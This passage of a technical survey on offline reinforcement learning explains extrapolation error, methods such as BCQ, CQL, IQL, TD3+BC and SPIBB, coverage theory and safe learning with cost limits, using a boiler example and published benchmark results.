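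On the expert's log, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. An expert's log contains almost only good actions, so the learner has to guess the value of nearly every alternative. Behavioural cloning did best on this log. The operator's quality is therefore a poor predictor of whether ordinary Q-learning will succeed.

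Fujimoto and colleagues identify two causes of extrapolation error besides missing actions. If outcomes are partly random, a few logged examples of an action may misrepresent what usually follows it. Training also minimises the average error over the log, so a network may be accurate in the situations where the operator spent most time but inaccurate in those the new policy would reach.

### Choosing only among logged actions

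Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), changes the maximum. In its simplest form, with a table, the target becomes

r + γ · max Q(s',a'), over those a' that the log contains in state s'

At high pressure this leaves only venting. The target for pushing in the normal state is therefore 1.5 + 0.9 · 9 = 9.6, which is correct, and the learned policy chooses to hold. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic system, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every state in the log. The log must consist of connected episodes, so that it also includes what happened after each recorded next state.

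When actions are continuous, a log hardly ever contains the same state twice, so BCQ can't look up which actions were logged in a given state. It trains a second network to generate actions similar to those in the log, draws n of them, adjusts each by at most Φ with a third network, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this amounts to cloning, and with very large values of both it approaches ordinary Q-learning. In the BCQ paper's experiments, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on every log. On a log from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with noise otherwise, BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert.

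BCQ can fail when a logged action had a lucky outcome. Suppose an operator once held at high pressure, and the pressure happened to fall by itself. In the log, holding then has an apparent value of 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, which is more than venting is worth. BCQ will hold at high pressure, even if this bursts the boiler one time in ten. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes a deterministic system.

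A log may also be too narrow to contain any better choice. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that even the methods designed for fixed logs failed to outperform the behaviour policy when all the data came from that one policy.

### Lowering unsupported values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but lowers the estimates of poorly supported ones, which is a form of pessimism. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. Averaged over the states in the log, the network minimises

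α · [average of Q(s,a) for a drawn from μ − average of Q(s,a) for a drawn from b] + ½ · average of (Q(s,a) − y)²

where y is the usual target, b the behaviour policy and μ a policy that favours the actions with the highest current estimates. The first average pushes high estimates down, and the second pushes logged actions up. As Levine and colleagues explain, the squared error anchors the estimates of logged actions to their targets, so most of the reduction falls on unlogged ones. At high pressure, nothing holds up the guess of 13 for pushing, and it sinks until pushing no longer looks attractive.

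For logged actions in a table, the minimum has an exact form:

Q(s,a) = y − α · (μ(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

The fraction is the importance ratio for one decision. If μ pushes in 10% of decisions in the boiler's normal state, the ratio for a push is 2 and the estimated value of a push falls by α. If μ always pushes, the ratio is 20 and the estimate falls by 19α. The more a policy departs from the old controller, the better its results have to look to outweigh the penalty. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy lies below its true value with high probability. The proof covers the policy's average value, and estimates for individual actions that b takes often may still be too high.

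The penalty depends on how common an action is, so it can also suppress a good action that is rare. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the expert's actions become rarer and are penalised more. For example, if an expert always takes the same one of three actions and half the log is random, that action makes up two thirds of the log, and a policy that always takes it is penalised by 0.5α. If 90% of the log is random, the action makes up 40%, and the penalty is 1.5α. A smaller α would help but would give less protection against unlogged actions.

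### Never evaluating an unlogged action

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, remove the guesses from training altogether. Their method, IQL, has three parts:

1. It fits a value V(s) for each state, using only logged actions, by minimising |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise.
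2. It fits Q(s,a) to r + γ · V(s') with the ordinary squared error.
3. It trains the policy by cloning the logged actions, each with the weight exp(β · (Q(s,a) − V(s))), so that actions with better estimates count more.

The formula in the first step gives an expectile of the logged actions' values, which is their average when τ = 0.5. With τ = 0.9, the formula penalises setting V below an action's value nine times as much as setting it equally far above, so V moves towards the value of the best logged action. V approaches that value as τ approaches 1. At high pressure the boiler log contains only vents, so V is the value of venting.

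Kostrikov and colleagues fit V separately from Q because an expectile of the raw targets would favour any action that once had a lucky outcome. IQL's second step averages over each action's outcomes, so the expectile is taken only over the choice of action. This works better for the operator who held at high pressure, but only if the log contains enough such holds to average.

The weakness is having to choose τ. Suppose pushing in the normal state is worth 1 point more than holding, and makes up 5% of the logged decisions. V is then 0.11 above the value of holding with τ = 0.7, 0.32 above it with τ = 0.9, and 0.84 above it with τ = 0.99. Raising τ gives a rare improvement more weight, but also makes V depend more on a few noisy examples. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking and running, and 0.9 for finding a way through mazes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*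 (2026) likewise describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and the noise in a finite sample. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%. Several seemingly minor details, such as whether the rewards are normalised, mattered about as much.

### Adding a cloning term

The simplest remedy is TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They took TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and changed one line so that the policy maximises the average over the log of

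λ · Q(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term rewards actions with high estimates and the second penalises distance from the logged action a. If the logged valve setting is 0.2 and the estimate is higher at 0.8, moving there adds a penalty of 0.36, so the policy moves only if λQ rises by more than that. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q so that changing the units of reward would not shift the balance between the terms. Without the cloning term, the policy performed poorly on all logs except some of the random ones. Performance also declined on some tasks when they changed 2.5 to 1, which is closer to cloning, or to 4, which is closer to ordinary TD3.

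The cloning term pulls the policy towards bad logged actions as strongly as towards good ones. This matters most when a log contains no good episode to copy. Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on simulated walking robots, where many logs include near-optimal episodes, and on a four-legged robot in mazes, where the medium and large mazes have few or none. Averaging their scores by type of task gives:

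| Task | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% of episodes | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9 logs) | 52 | 74 | 75 | 78 | 77 |
| Small maze (2 logs) | 50 | 57 | 75 | 79 | 75 |
| Medium maze (2 logs) | 0 | 8 | 7 | 57 | 71 |
| Large maze (2 logs) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 44 |

On walking and running tasks, copying the best tenth of the episodes works almost as well as the more elaborate methods. In the larger mazes, the robot has to join pieces of different routes, and only CQL and IQL do this with any success.

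This kind of stitching requires repeated updates. In a small U-shaped maze, Kostrikov and colleagues used a log of one optimal episode and 99 random ones. A method that estimated only the behaviour policy's value, then improved on that policy once, gave almost no value to places far from the goal, because a random walker starting there rarely reaches it. IQL propagated value back from the goal step by step and found a much better policy.

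### Unlogged states and learned models

All four remedies control which actions enter the value estimates, but the finished policy, like a cloned one, can still reach states missing from the log. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, compared the states that policies visited on a simulated running robot with those in the log. Policies from CQL and TD3+BC tended to drift into unlogged states of extremely low value. A small error in an action, random variation in the system or an outside disturbance such as wind can cause this drift.

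Drift of this kind may explain an earlier finding by Fujimoto and Gu, who ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Policies trained with live interaction varied little, but all the offline ones varied a lot, including those from TD3+BC, which always choose the same action in the same state. Performance also depended on exactly when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states they did not see, and they question whether such policies are ready for safety-critical use. A plant operator cannot see this risk from the average scores in the table above.

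Model-based methods first learn from the log to predict the next state and the reward, then train the policy in episodes simulated with the learned model. The model's predictions of what happens after holding at high pressure are guesses, as Q's are, so designers usually keep the simulated episodes short or subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain.

Mao and colleagues use a model to predict only one step ahead. They shift logged states by small random amounts and train the policy to choose actions that, according to the model, lead back to valuable logged states. This resembles training ALVINN to recover by using shifted road images, but it relies on a learned model instead of geometry. The method will therefore work only for states close enough to the log for the model to be accurate.

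*Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) uses a model to join pieces of logged episodes into better episodes for training. Adding these episodes improved TD3+BC on every task tested, and the combination significantly outperformed the other value-learning methods on six of nine comparable tasks.

Plants often have too little data for these methods. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching* that most offline methods need large logs and generalise poorly because they keep the policy close to the logged actions. Their method uses a compressed description of the system to choose a desirable next state, then works out which action leads there. They make the description reliable with little data by requiring it to respect a symmetry between motion forwards and backwards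 in time. They report large improvements on small logs, including in a test environment for real industrial control. Being able to choose unlogged actions is useful if the symmetry holds in the plant, but it also removes a restriction that protected against bad guesses.

### When value learning beats cloning

Cloning estimates no values and so avoids extrapolation error. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when the extra trouble of value learning is worthwhile. For tasks in which an episode earns at most 1 point in total, they bound how far each method falls short of the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

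cloning: (C − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

pessimistic value learning: √(C · S · H/N) + C · S · H/N

where S is the number of states, N the number of logged decisions and H the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). C is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. It equals 1 if the log comes from that policy and grows as coverage gets worse.

The first term for cloning does not shrink with more data. If H is 100 and C is 1.01, it is 0.5, or half of the maximum return. But with a perfect log (C = 1) and S · H/N = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 for cloning and about 0.11 for value learning. Kumar and colleagues also proved that when the log is perfect, no offline method can do better than cloning in the worst case, because the remaining errors occur in states missing from the log.

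They identify three conditions that favour value learning:

- The system starts from different states in use than in the log. Even a perfect expert's log is then imperfect for the new task.
- Only a few decisions are critical. A robot can cross a wide room in many ways but has to steer precisely through the door. A value learner can find out from the rewards which deviations are harmless, while cloning tries to copy every detail. On a cliff path, where every step is critical, this advantage disappears.
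- The log is noisy and the task long. If the noise makes the log cover what the best policy would do, the bound for value learning grows with the square root of the horizon, while the bound for cloning grows in proportion to it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks with several stages, using CQL and equal amounts of data. The figures are success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert log | Untuned CQL, expert log | Tuned CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
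|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

CQL without tuning was no better than cloning overall. Tuning helped considerably, and Kumar and colleagues did it without new trials, by watching how the value estimates developed during training and adjusting the network. But the largest gain came from using a different log, which included failed attempts by a noisy version of the expert. A value learner can learn from these failures what to avoid, whereas cloning would copy them. Collecting such a log is harmless in a simulator, but on a real plant it would mean causing real failures.

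The advantage is much smaller with human data. On four tasks in which a simulated hand learns from human demonstrations, Kumar and colleagues report these success rates:

| Task | Cloning | Untuned CQL | Tuned CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 71% | 63% | 78% |
| Door | 86% | 70% | 79% |
| Pen | 73% | 64% | 74% |
| Relocate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and most of the differences between cloning and tuned CQL are within the variation between runs. Cloning also had an advantage because its score was taken from its best point during training. Kostrikov and colleagues similarly found that most methods did about as well as imitation on hand tasks. On their human data, IQL scored 72 on the pen task, cloning 64 and CQL 38, and no method scored above 10 on the other three tasks. Their score for cloning on the hammer task was 1.2, far from the 71% above,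 so the two papers clearly differ in measurement or training, and scores should be compared only within each paper.

The best method therefore depends on the log. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, re-implemented the leading methods and ran them on logs ranging from random behaviour to expert demonstrations. No method outperformed the others at both ends of this range. They attribute this to how strongly each method assumes that the logged behaviour was optimal, an assumption that helps with an expert's log but hurts with a poor one. They also designed a method that performed well across the range and did not require the log's quality to be known in advance.

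An engineer with a plant's records may not know where in this range they fall. *Expert or not?* (2025), a paper on assessing the quality of such data, notes that logs often mix expert behaviour with behaviour irrelevant to the task, and that cloning can then perform poorly. With a simulator, the engineer could test policies from several methods and keep the best. On a real plant, that would mean letting each untested policy run the equipment or relying on estimates from the same log.

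## How much the logs must cover

A value learner can only be as good as the decisions its log contains. Theorists measure how well a log covers a policy with the concentrability coefficient. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, define it for any policy as the smallest number C for which

d(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C in every state s and for every action a

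Here d(s,a) is the share of the policy's decisions in which it takes action a in state s, with later decisions counting for less, and μ(s,a) is the share of logged decisions with that state and action. If C = 10, no combination of state and action is more than ten times as common in the policy's decisions as in the log.

Each ratio is the product of a state part and an action part. The state part compares how often the state occurs under the policy with how often it occurs in the log. The action part is the importance ratio for a single decision, which compares how often the action occurs in that state under the policy and in the log. As calculated earlier, the action part is 2 for a boiler policy that pushes in 10% of its normal-state decisions and 20 for one that always pushes. It is infinite for a policy that pushes at high pressure, because the log contains no pushes at high pressure.

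The state part depends on how the boiler responds. Suppose, as before, that a push always leads to high pressure and a vent always leads back to normal. In the long run, these are the largest ratios:

| Policy | Largest action part | Full coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes 10% of the time in the normal state, vents at high pressure | 2 | 1.9 |
| Always pushes in the normal state, vents at high pressure | 20 | 10.5 |
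| Sometimes pushes at high pressure | infinite | infinite |

The full coefficient for constant pushing is only about half of the action part, because this policy spends half of its time in the normal state, while the old controller spends 95% of its time there. The policy also vents 10.5 times as often as the controller did in the log, although both follow the same rule for when to vent.

### Covering every policy or one good policy

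Early theory required the log to cover every possible policy, so that a learner could evaluate all of them. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out how demanding this is in a game like Go, where almost every position is reachable by some policy. A log that contains all positions and moves equally often meets the requirement in theory, but its coverage coefficient grows with the number of positions, and so does the amount of data needed.

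More recent theory requires the log to cover only the best policy. The coefficient for that policy is C\*, written as C in the earlier comparison with cloning. With the boiler rewards from the previous section, the best policy always holds in the normal state. About 90% of the decisions in the log are of this kind, so C\* is about 1.1, even though the coefficient for covering every policy is infinite.

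C\* is never below 1. The policy's shares and the log's shares each add up to 1, so if some decisions are less common under the policy than in the log, others must be more common. C\* equals 1 only when all the shares match. The log is then pure expert data, which is the case that favours cloning.

An engineer cannot calculate C\* from the log, because that would require knowing the best policy. If holding this boiler at high pressure were harmless and profitable, the best policy would do it and C\* would be infinite, but the log would be exactly the same.

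### How pessimism uses partial coverage

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2021 analysis by Rashidinejad and others to explain why logs that cover one policy can be enough. Its simplest example has a single decision with two actions. The first action's reward averages 1 and the second's averages 0. Each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains the first action thousands of times and the second once.

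C\* is very close to 1, but a learner that picks the action with the higher observed average still chooses wrongly about 16% of the time. This error rate is the chance that the single observation of the second action exceeds 1, so more observations of the first action do not change it.

A pessimistic learner first subtracts a penalty from each average:

√(2 · ln(4A/δ) / n)

where A is the number of actions, n is how often the log contains the action, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 3.2 for an action logged once and 0.03 for one logged 10,000 times. The second action's single observation would now have to exceed about 4.2, which happens about once in 60,000 logs.

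The general argument has three steps:

1. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every observed average is within one penalty of the truth. Each lowered estimate is therefore below the action's true value.
2. The best action's lowered estimate is at most two penalties below its true value.
3. The learner picks the action with the highest lowered estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's, and the chosen action's true value is higher still.

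The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however little the log contains about the others. Since the best action appears about N/C\* times in a log of N decisions, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(C\*/N). The same argument works with any other action in place of the best one, so a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best of the well-logged actions, even if some unlogged action would be better.

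For tasks with many decisions, Chen and colleagues describe a method that estimates from the log how each action changes the state, then computes values in that estimated model, subtracting a penalty from every action at every round. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of logged decisions it needs is

N ≈ S · C\* / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

where S is the number of states and ε the accepted shortfall from the best policy's value. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any method, there are systems on which it misses the target at least a quarter of the time if the log is smaller than this by more than a constant factor.

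By this formula, a log with twice the C\* has to be twice as long, and halving the accepted shortfall requires four times as much data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 1,000 if ε stays the same. But it also makes the total reward ten times as large, so the requirement grows only tenfold for the same percentage shortfall.

The method can be run without a value for C\*. It can also succeed with too little data to estimate the whole system. With 1,000 states and ten actions, a full model has about ten million transition probabilities, most of which concern decisions that a good policy never makes. Chen and colleagues compare this method with a learner that can try any action in any state of a simulator. The formula for that learner has the number of actions in place of C\*. If C\* is smaller than the number of actions, learning from a good log can therefore require less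 data than free experimentation, at least for a policy judged only from its usual starting states.

These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate count for each combination.
- The recorded state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, which rules out hidden confounders.
- Each logged decision is an independent draw. Plant records are continuous sequences, but Chen and colleagues say that the analysis can often be extended to them.
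- The reward function is known, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The boiler's rewards range from −100 to 1.5, so a shortfall of 1 point is about 0.01 on this scale, and the formula demands about 10,000 times as much data as for a shortfall of 1.

The first assumption fails for most real equipment, because sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly. With a neural network there is nothing to count, and Rashidinejad and colleagues cite evidence that the usual substitutes for counts are unreliable. Their method directly learns the ratio of how often the policy makes each decision to how often that decision appears in the log. It reaches the best possible rate in N without counting, but it needs suitable families of functions for the ratios and the values.

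### When coverage is not enough

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that good coverage and the right kind of function are not sufficient when a learner has to generalise across many states. Their result holds even under conditions very favourable to the learner. There are two actions, the log covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, which between them include the true values of every policy.

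Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed systems in which every method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a modest number of examples would be enough to choose between two candidates. A plant described by 60 on/off sensors has about 10¹⁸ possible states, and the cube root of that is about a million. Every three additional sensors double the cube root.

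The difficulty comes from over-coverage, which means that the log includes states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations that hide how the reachable part of the system behaves. A second theorem assumes that the data come from states that real policies visit. Even then, the number of samples required is at least roughly the cube root of the number of states, unless it is exponential in the coverage coefficient or in the effective horizon. Together, the theorems rule out any general guarantee that a moderate log is enough when it covers everything and the chosen function family contains the true function.

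A stronger condition on the functions, called Bellman completeness, restores the guarantee. It requires that applying one exact round of Q-learning's update to any candidate value function, right or wrong, gives a function that is also a candidate. This is hard to ensure because adding candidates can break it. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the true values, but it also adds functions whose updates may fall outside what it can express.

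Che lists a 2024 result showing that complete episodes can also help when value functions are weighted sums of known features. If the log covers every policy, a moderate amount of data is enough when it consists of complete episodes, but not when it consists of isolated decisions. This is a reason to keep logged episodes whole and in order.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved an earlier impossibility result for a weaker kind of coverage. They assumed that every policy's value is a weighted sum of known features and that all the features vary well across the log. In supervised learning, these conditions are enough to estimate the weights accurately, but in reinforcement learning the amount of data needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

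An invented example shows how this can happen. A machine runs for 20 steps, and engineers know that at every step a machine at full load is worth exactly twice as much as one at half load. The log contains only decisions made at half load. Before the last step, each decision earns no reward and leads to full load at the next step. Full load at one step is therefore worth twice as much as full load at the next, and its value at the first step is 2²⁰, or about a million, times the average reward for half load at the last step.

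To tell a machine worth 1 from one worth 0, the engineers have to detect an average reward of about one millionth. If individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, this takes about a trillion measurements, and every additional step quadruples the number. The engineers have the correct formula, but the log contains no step that a machine starts at full load. Wang, Foster and Kakade show that engineers can't rely on such a formula in place of a log that covers the states themselves.

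### Improving on the operator

Engineers who cannot verify any of these conditions can aim for a weaker guarantee, which compares the new policy with the old operator instead of the best policy. The operator's own concentrability coefficient is 1, whatever the log contains. Laroche and colleagues (2019) used this approach in safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which keeps the logged behaviour wherever data are scarce.

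SPIBB requires the operator's action probabilities and a minimum number of logged examples, such as 100. In each state, an action with fewer examples than the minimum keeps the probability the operator gave it. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

Suppose the boiler log contains 9,500 holds and 500 pushes in the normal state, and 500 vents at high pressure. With a threshold of 100, the rule works out as follows:

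- **Normal state.** Holding and pushing are both above the threshold, so the new policy always takes the one that looks better. Venting has no examples and keeps its old probability, zero.
- **High pressure.** Holding and pushing have no examples and keep a probability of zero. All the remaining probability goes to venting.

The new policy may change how often it pushes the boiler in the normal state, but it always vents at high pressure, so a wrong estimate for holding there, like the one Q-learning made in the previous section, has no effect. A log a tenth as long would contain only 50 pushes, so the policy would keep pushing 5% of the time and holding otherwise. With the original log and a threshold of 1,000, the policy would be identical to the old controller.

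SPIBB can bound the loss because the two policies differ only in how they use well-logged actions. For immediate rewards between 0 and 1 in the normal state, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average reward over 500 pushes is within 0.066 of its true value and the average over 9,500 holds is within 0.015. So if pushing has the higher average and the new policy always pushes, it can earn at most about 0.08 less per decision than the old controller. Over many decisions, errors about the next state add to this loss, so the full bound also grows with the effective horizon and the number of states. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold.

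A high threshold thus reduces any loss but leaves less room for improvement. The rule also preserves the operator's rare mistakes. If a human operator held at high pressure in 1% of cases, too few to reach the threshold, the new policy would do the same. The guarantee is only that the new policy will not be much worse than the operator.

### Randomised actions and unvisited states

A boiler controller that chose its actions by coin toss would soon try every action in each state, because the boiler has only two states. In a system with a longer memory, random actions can leave important states unvisited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* demonstrates this with a simulated firm that offers each of 40 successive customers one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. Customers get used to discounts, so the higher the average discount so far, the less likely the next customer is to buy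 at a given price.

The experiment compares three logs of 500 episodes each. In the uniform log, the firm picks every discount at random. In the incumbent log, it follows a rule that maximises immediate profit, with 30% random exploration. In the mixed log, it follows one of seven past pricing policies in each episode, with the same exploration. The experiment uses the logs to rank six candidate policies, one of which was learned offline. The best candidate never offers a discount, apart from the same exploration, and has a true value of 3.95. The worst has a true value of 3.61.

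These are the results when fitted Q evaluation estimates the values:

| Log | Correlation with the true ranking | Loss from choosing the top-ranked policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Incumbent | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Choosing a candidate at random would lose 0.20 on average, so the uniform log was useless for choosing one, even though it contains every discount equally often. The average of forty random discounts is almost always near the middle of the range. The best policy keeps this average low, and 75% of its decisions occur at averages below the 1st percentile of the uniform log. The figure is 90% for the incumbent log. It is zero for the mixed log, because a policy that consistently charged full price had reached those low averages.

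Reweighting had the same difficulty. For the best policy, the uniform log had an effective sample size of about 1.5 episodes out of 500, compared with 69 for the mixed log. The mixed log had an advantage because four of the six candidates closely resembled policies that had produced it. The candidate learned offline did not, and the mixed log's effective sample size for it was also only 1.5. Fitted Q evaluation still estimated that candidate's value accurately from the mixed log, probably because the log covered the states the candidate visits.

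Random variation in the logged actions has to persist for about as long as their effects take to build up. If that takes 40 decisions, running one rule for a whole episode and another for the next helps more than varying each decision independently.

### What a careful operator leaves out

The log of a cautious, consistent operator is safe to collect but contains little evidence about alternatives. Suppose it takes 500 pushes to estimate accurately what pushing does. A controller that pushes in 5% of its normal-state decisions needs 10,000 such decisions, and one that pushes in 1% needs 50,000. The boiler undergoes 500 pushes either way, so pushing less often spreads the risk over a longer period without reducing the total, unless the operator can choose moments when a push is less dangerous.

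Wide coverage matters little if the operator is already close to optimal. The economics survey also trained several learners on a simulated pricing task in which the logged policy was nearly as good as possible. Cloning reached 96.8% of the best possible return and the pessimistic methods about 92%. Making the logged actions more random hardly changed the results for cloning and two of the three pessimistic methods. A learner without pessimism stayed between 17% and 27% at every level of randomness, so wider coverage alone was not enough to make it perform well.

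If the operator consistently avoids the best action, no method can make up for the missing evidence. In another of the survey's examples, a firm decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The best policy replaces it at high mileage, but that decision was deliberately left out of the log. At high mileage, the true value of replacing the engine is 4.3 and that of keeping it is 4.1. An ordinary learner estimated the value of replacing at 0 and a pessimistic one at −2.8. Both estimated the value of keeping at 2.0, so either would keep the old engine. The loss is small in this case, but no one could work out its size from the log alone.

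An action missing from the logs may be deadly, like holding at high pressure on the boiler, or it may be an improvement that nobody has tried. Operators often know which, and they can record why they avoid it without trying it. Pooling logs from several careful operators with different habits can fill some of the gaps without anyone taking an unfamiliar risk, but actions that all of them avoid will still be missing.

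## Whether safe logs produce a safe policy

A log without accidents may not produce a safe policy, because it contains little information about where the danger begins. For example, if a boiler controller vented every time the pressure rose, its log doesn't show how long the boiler could safely have gone without venting.

### Missing accidents

People who demonstrate a task rarely show how it fails, since a failure can wreck the equipment. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example of what a learner infers from such demonstrations. An agent crosses a grid of 64 cells from one corner to the opposite one, and some of the cells are unsafe. At each step it has a 20% chance of moving at random instead of as intended. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. It used an earlier method by Abbeel and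 Ng to infer how much the expert valued each cell, then computed the best policy for those values. That policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learner had learned where the goal was, but it gave the unsafe cells about the same value as their neighbours.

The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell in 24.6% of runs, so the 10,000 clean demonstrations must have been selected. The chance that even 100 unselected runs would all be clean is about one in two trillion. A plant that deletes the records of failed runs makes the same selection, and its log makes the operators look safer than they were.

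Even if a complete log of 10,000 episodes contains no accidents, the true accident rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because at that rate about one in twenty logs of this length would have none.

A crash can also become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet. But if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid the wall. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe but infeasible. They can enter a robot's log when a person stops the robot just before a collision. The log then ends in a state that counts as safe, and a learner cannot tell that a crash would have followed.

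### Learning with a cost limit

If a log does contain violations, engineers can record the harm as a separate number, the cost, next to the reward. The task is then to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those that satisfy

average total cost ≤ κ

where κ is the limit. Many methods turn the limit into a price, λ, and subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Suppose a furnace earns 10 points at an average cost of 8 when it runs fast, and 6 points at a cost of 2 when it runs slowly, and the limit is 5. At any price below 2/3 the learner prefers to run it fast, and at any higher price slowly. Choosing between the two by coin toss earns 8 points at an average cost of exactly 5. This satisfies the limit, although half of the runs have an average cost well above it.

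Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced O3SRL, which searches for the right safety penalty weight during training. It has five candidate weights between 0 and 5. It picks one, trains the policy for ten small steps with TD3+BC on the adjusted rewards, and then changes how likely it is to pick that weight again. While the policy seems to exceed the safety limit, high weights become more likely. The method avoids a separate off-policy evaluation in each round, because errors in those evaluations could build up.

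They tested O3SRL on DSRL, a benchmark that supplies standard logs for this kind of learning. In the eight tasks they report, a simulated ball, car, drone or ant-like robot either runs between two boundaries or circles inside a restricted area. Reward is on a scale from the lowest to the highest return achieved on the task. A policy counts as safe if its average cost stays within the limit, here a strict 5 per episode. These are the results, with rewards averaged over all eight tasks:

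| Method | How it treats costs | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Clones only the episodes that kept to the limit | 1 | 0.46 |
| BEAR-Lag | Adjusts a price on cost | 1 | 0.46 |
| COptiDICE | Corrects how often the policy visits each state | 1 | 0.55 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a desired reward and cost | 2 | 0.61 |
| CCAC | Makes policy and values depend on the limit | 4 | 0.59 |
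| CPQ | Treats unlogged actions as unsafe | 5 | 0.30 |
| CAPS | Switches between policies trained in advance | 6 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | Tries to stay where it can avoid every violation | 6 | 0.37 |
| O3SRL | Searches for the right price | 8 | 0.51 |

BC-Safe is the most direct test of whether safe logs are enough to produce a safe policy. It copied only episodes that stayed within the limit, yet the policy it learned broke the limit on seven of the eight tasks and reached more than four times the limit on two of them. Compounding errors are a likely reason.

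O3SRL's perfect record also needs a qualification, because one of its three trained policies for the drone's running task was unsafe. Cost on that task averaged 0.68 of the limit over the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two of the runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the limit. An engineer who trains only once might get the unsafe policy.

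### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

When the logs don't record what is unsafe, a learner can try to infer the constraint from what experts avoid. Suppose a driver always steers a delivery robot around one corner of a warehouse, although going straight through would save a minute. After a few dozen detours, the learner can reasonably conclude that something in that corner is worth avoiding, because a driver who cared only about speed would go straight through.

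This inference only works if the learner knows what the driver was trying to achieve and the driver was good at it. Otherwise the learner may conclude that a place is dangerous when the driver avoided it only out of habit. The learner also can't infer anything about places that no useful route crosses, because the driver would avoid them whether or not they were dangerous. With a fixed controller, the inference is about the designer. The boiler controller gives up reward by venting at high pressure, which suggests that its designer expected trouble from holding. But a designer who was merely cautious would have written the same rule as one who knew that the boiler would burst.

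Zhou and Li therefore add an explicit safety requirement to the demonstrations, such as a less than 5% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. A program called a model checker calculates this probability for each policy the learner proposes. If the probability is too high, the checker returns paths that lead to unsafe cells, and the learner looks for a policy that resembles the expert but avoids those paths. With the 5% requirement, the final policy had a 4.2% chance of entering an unsafe cell, compared with 24.6% for the expert. The checker needs a list of the unsafe cells and the probability of every move, which the demonstrations don't provide.

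### Generating the missing violations

The method proposed by Xue and colleagues, PROCO, replaces the list of unsafe states with a description in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. The learner fits several models of the system to the log, each of which predicts the next state.
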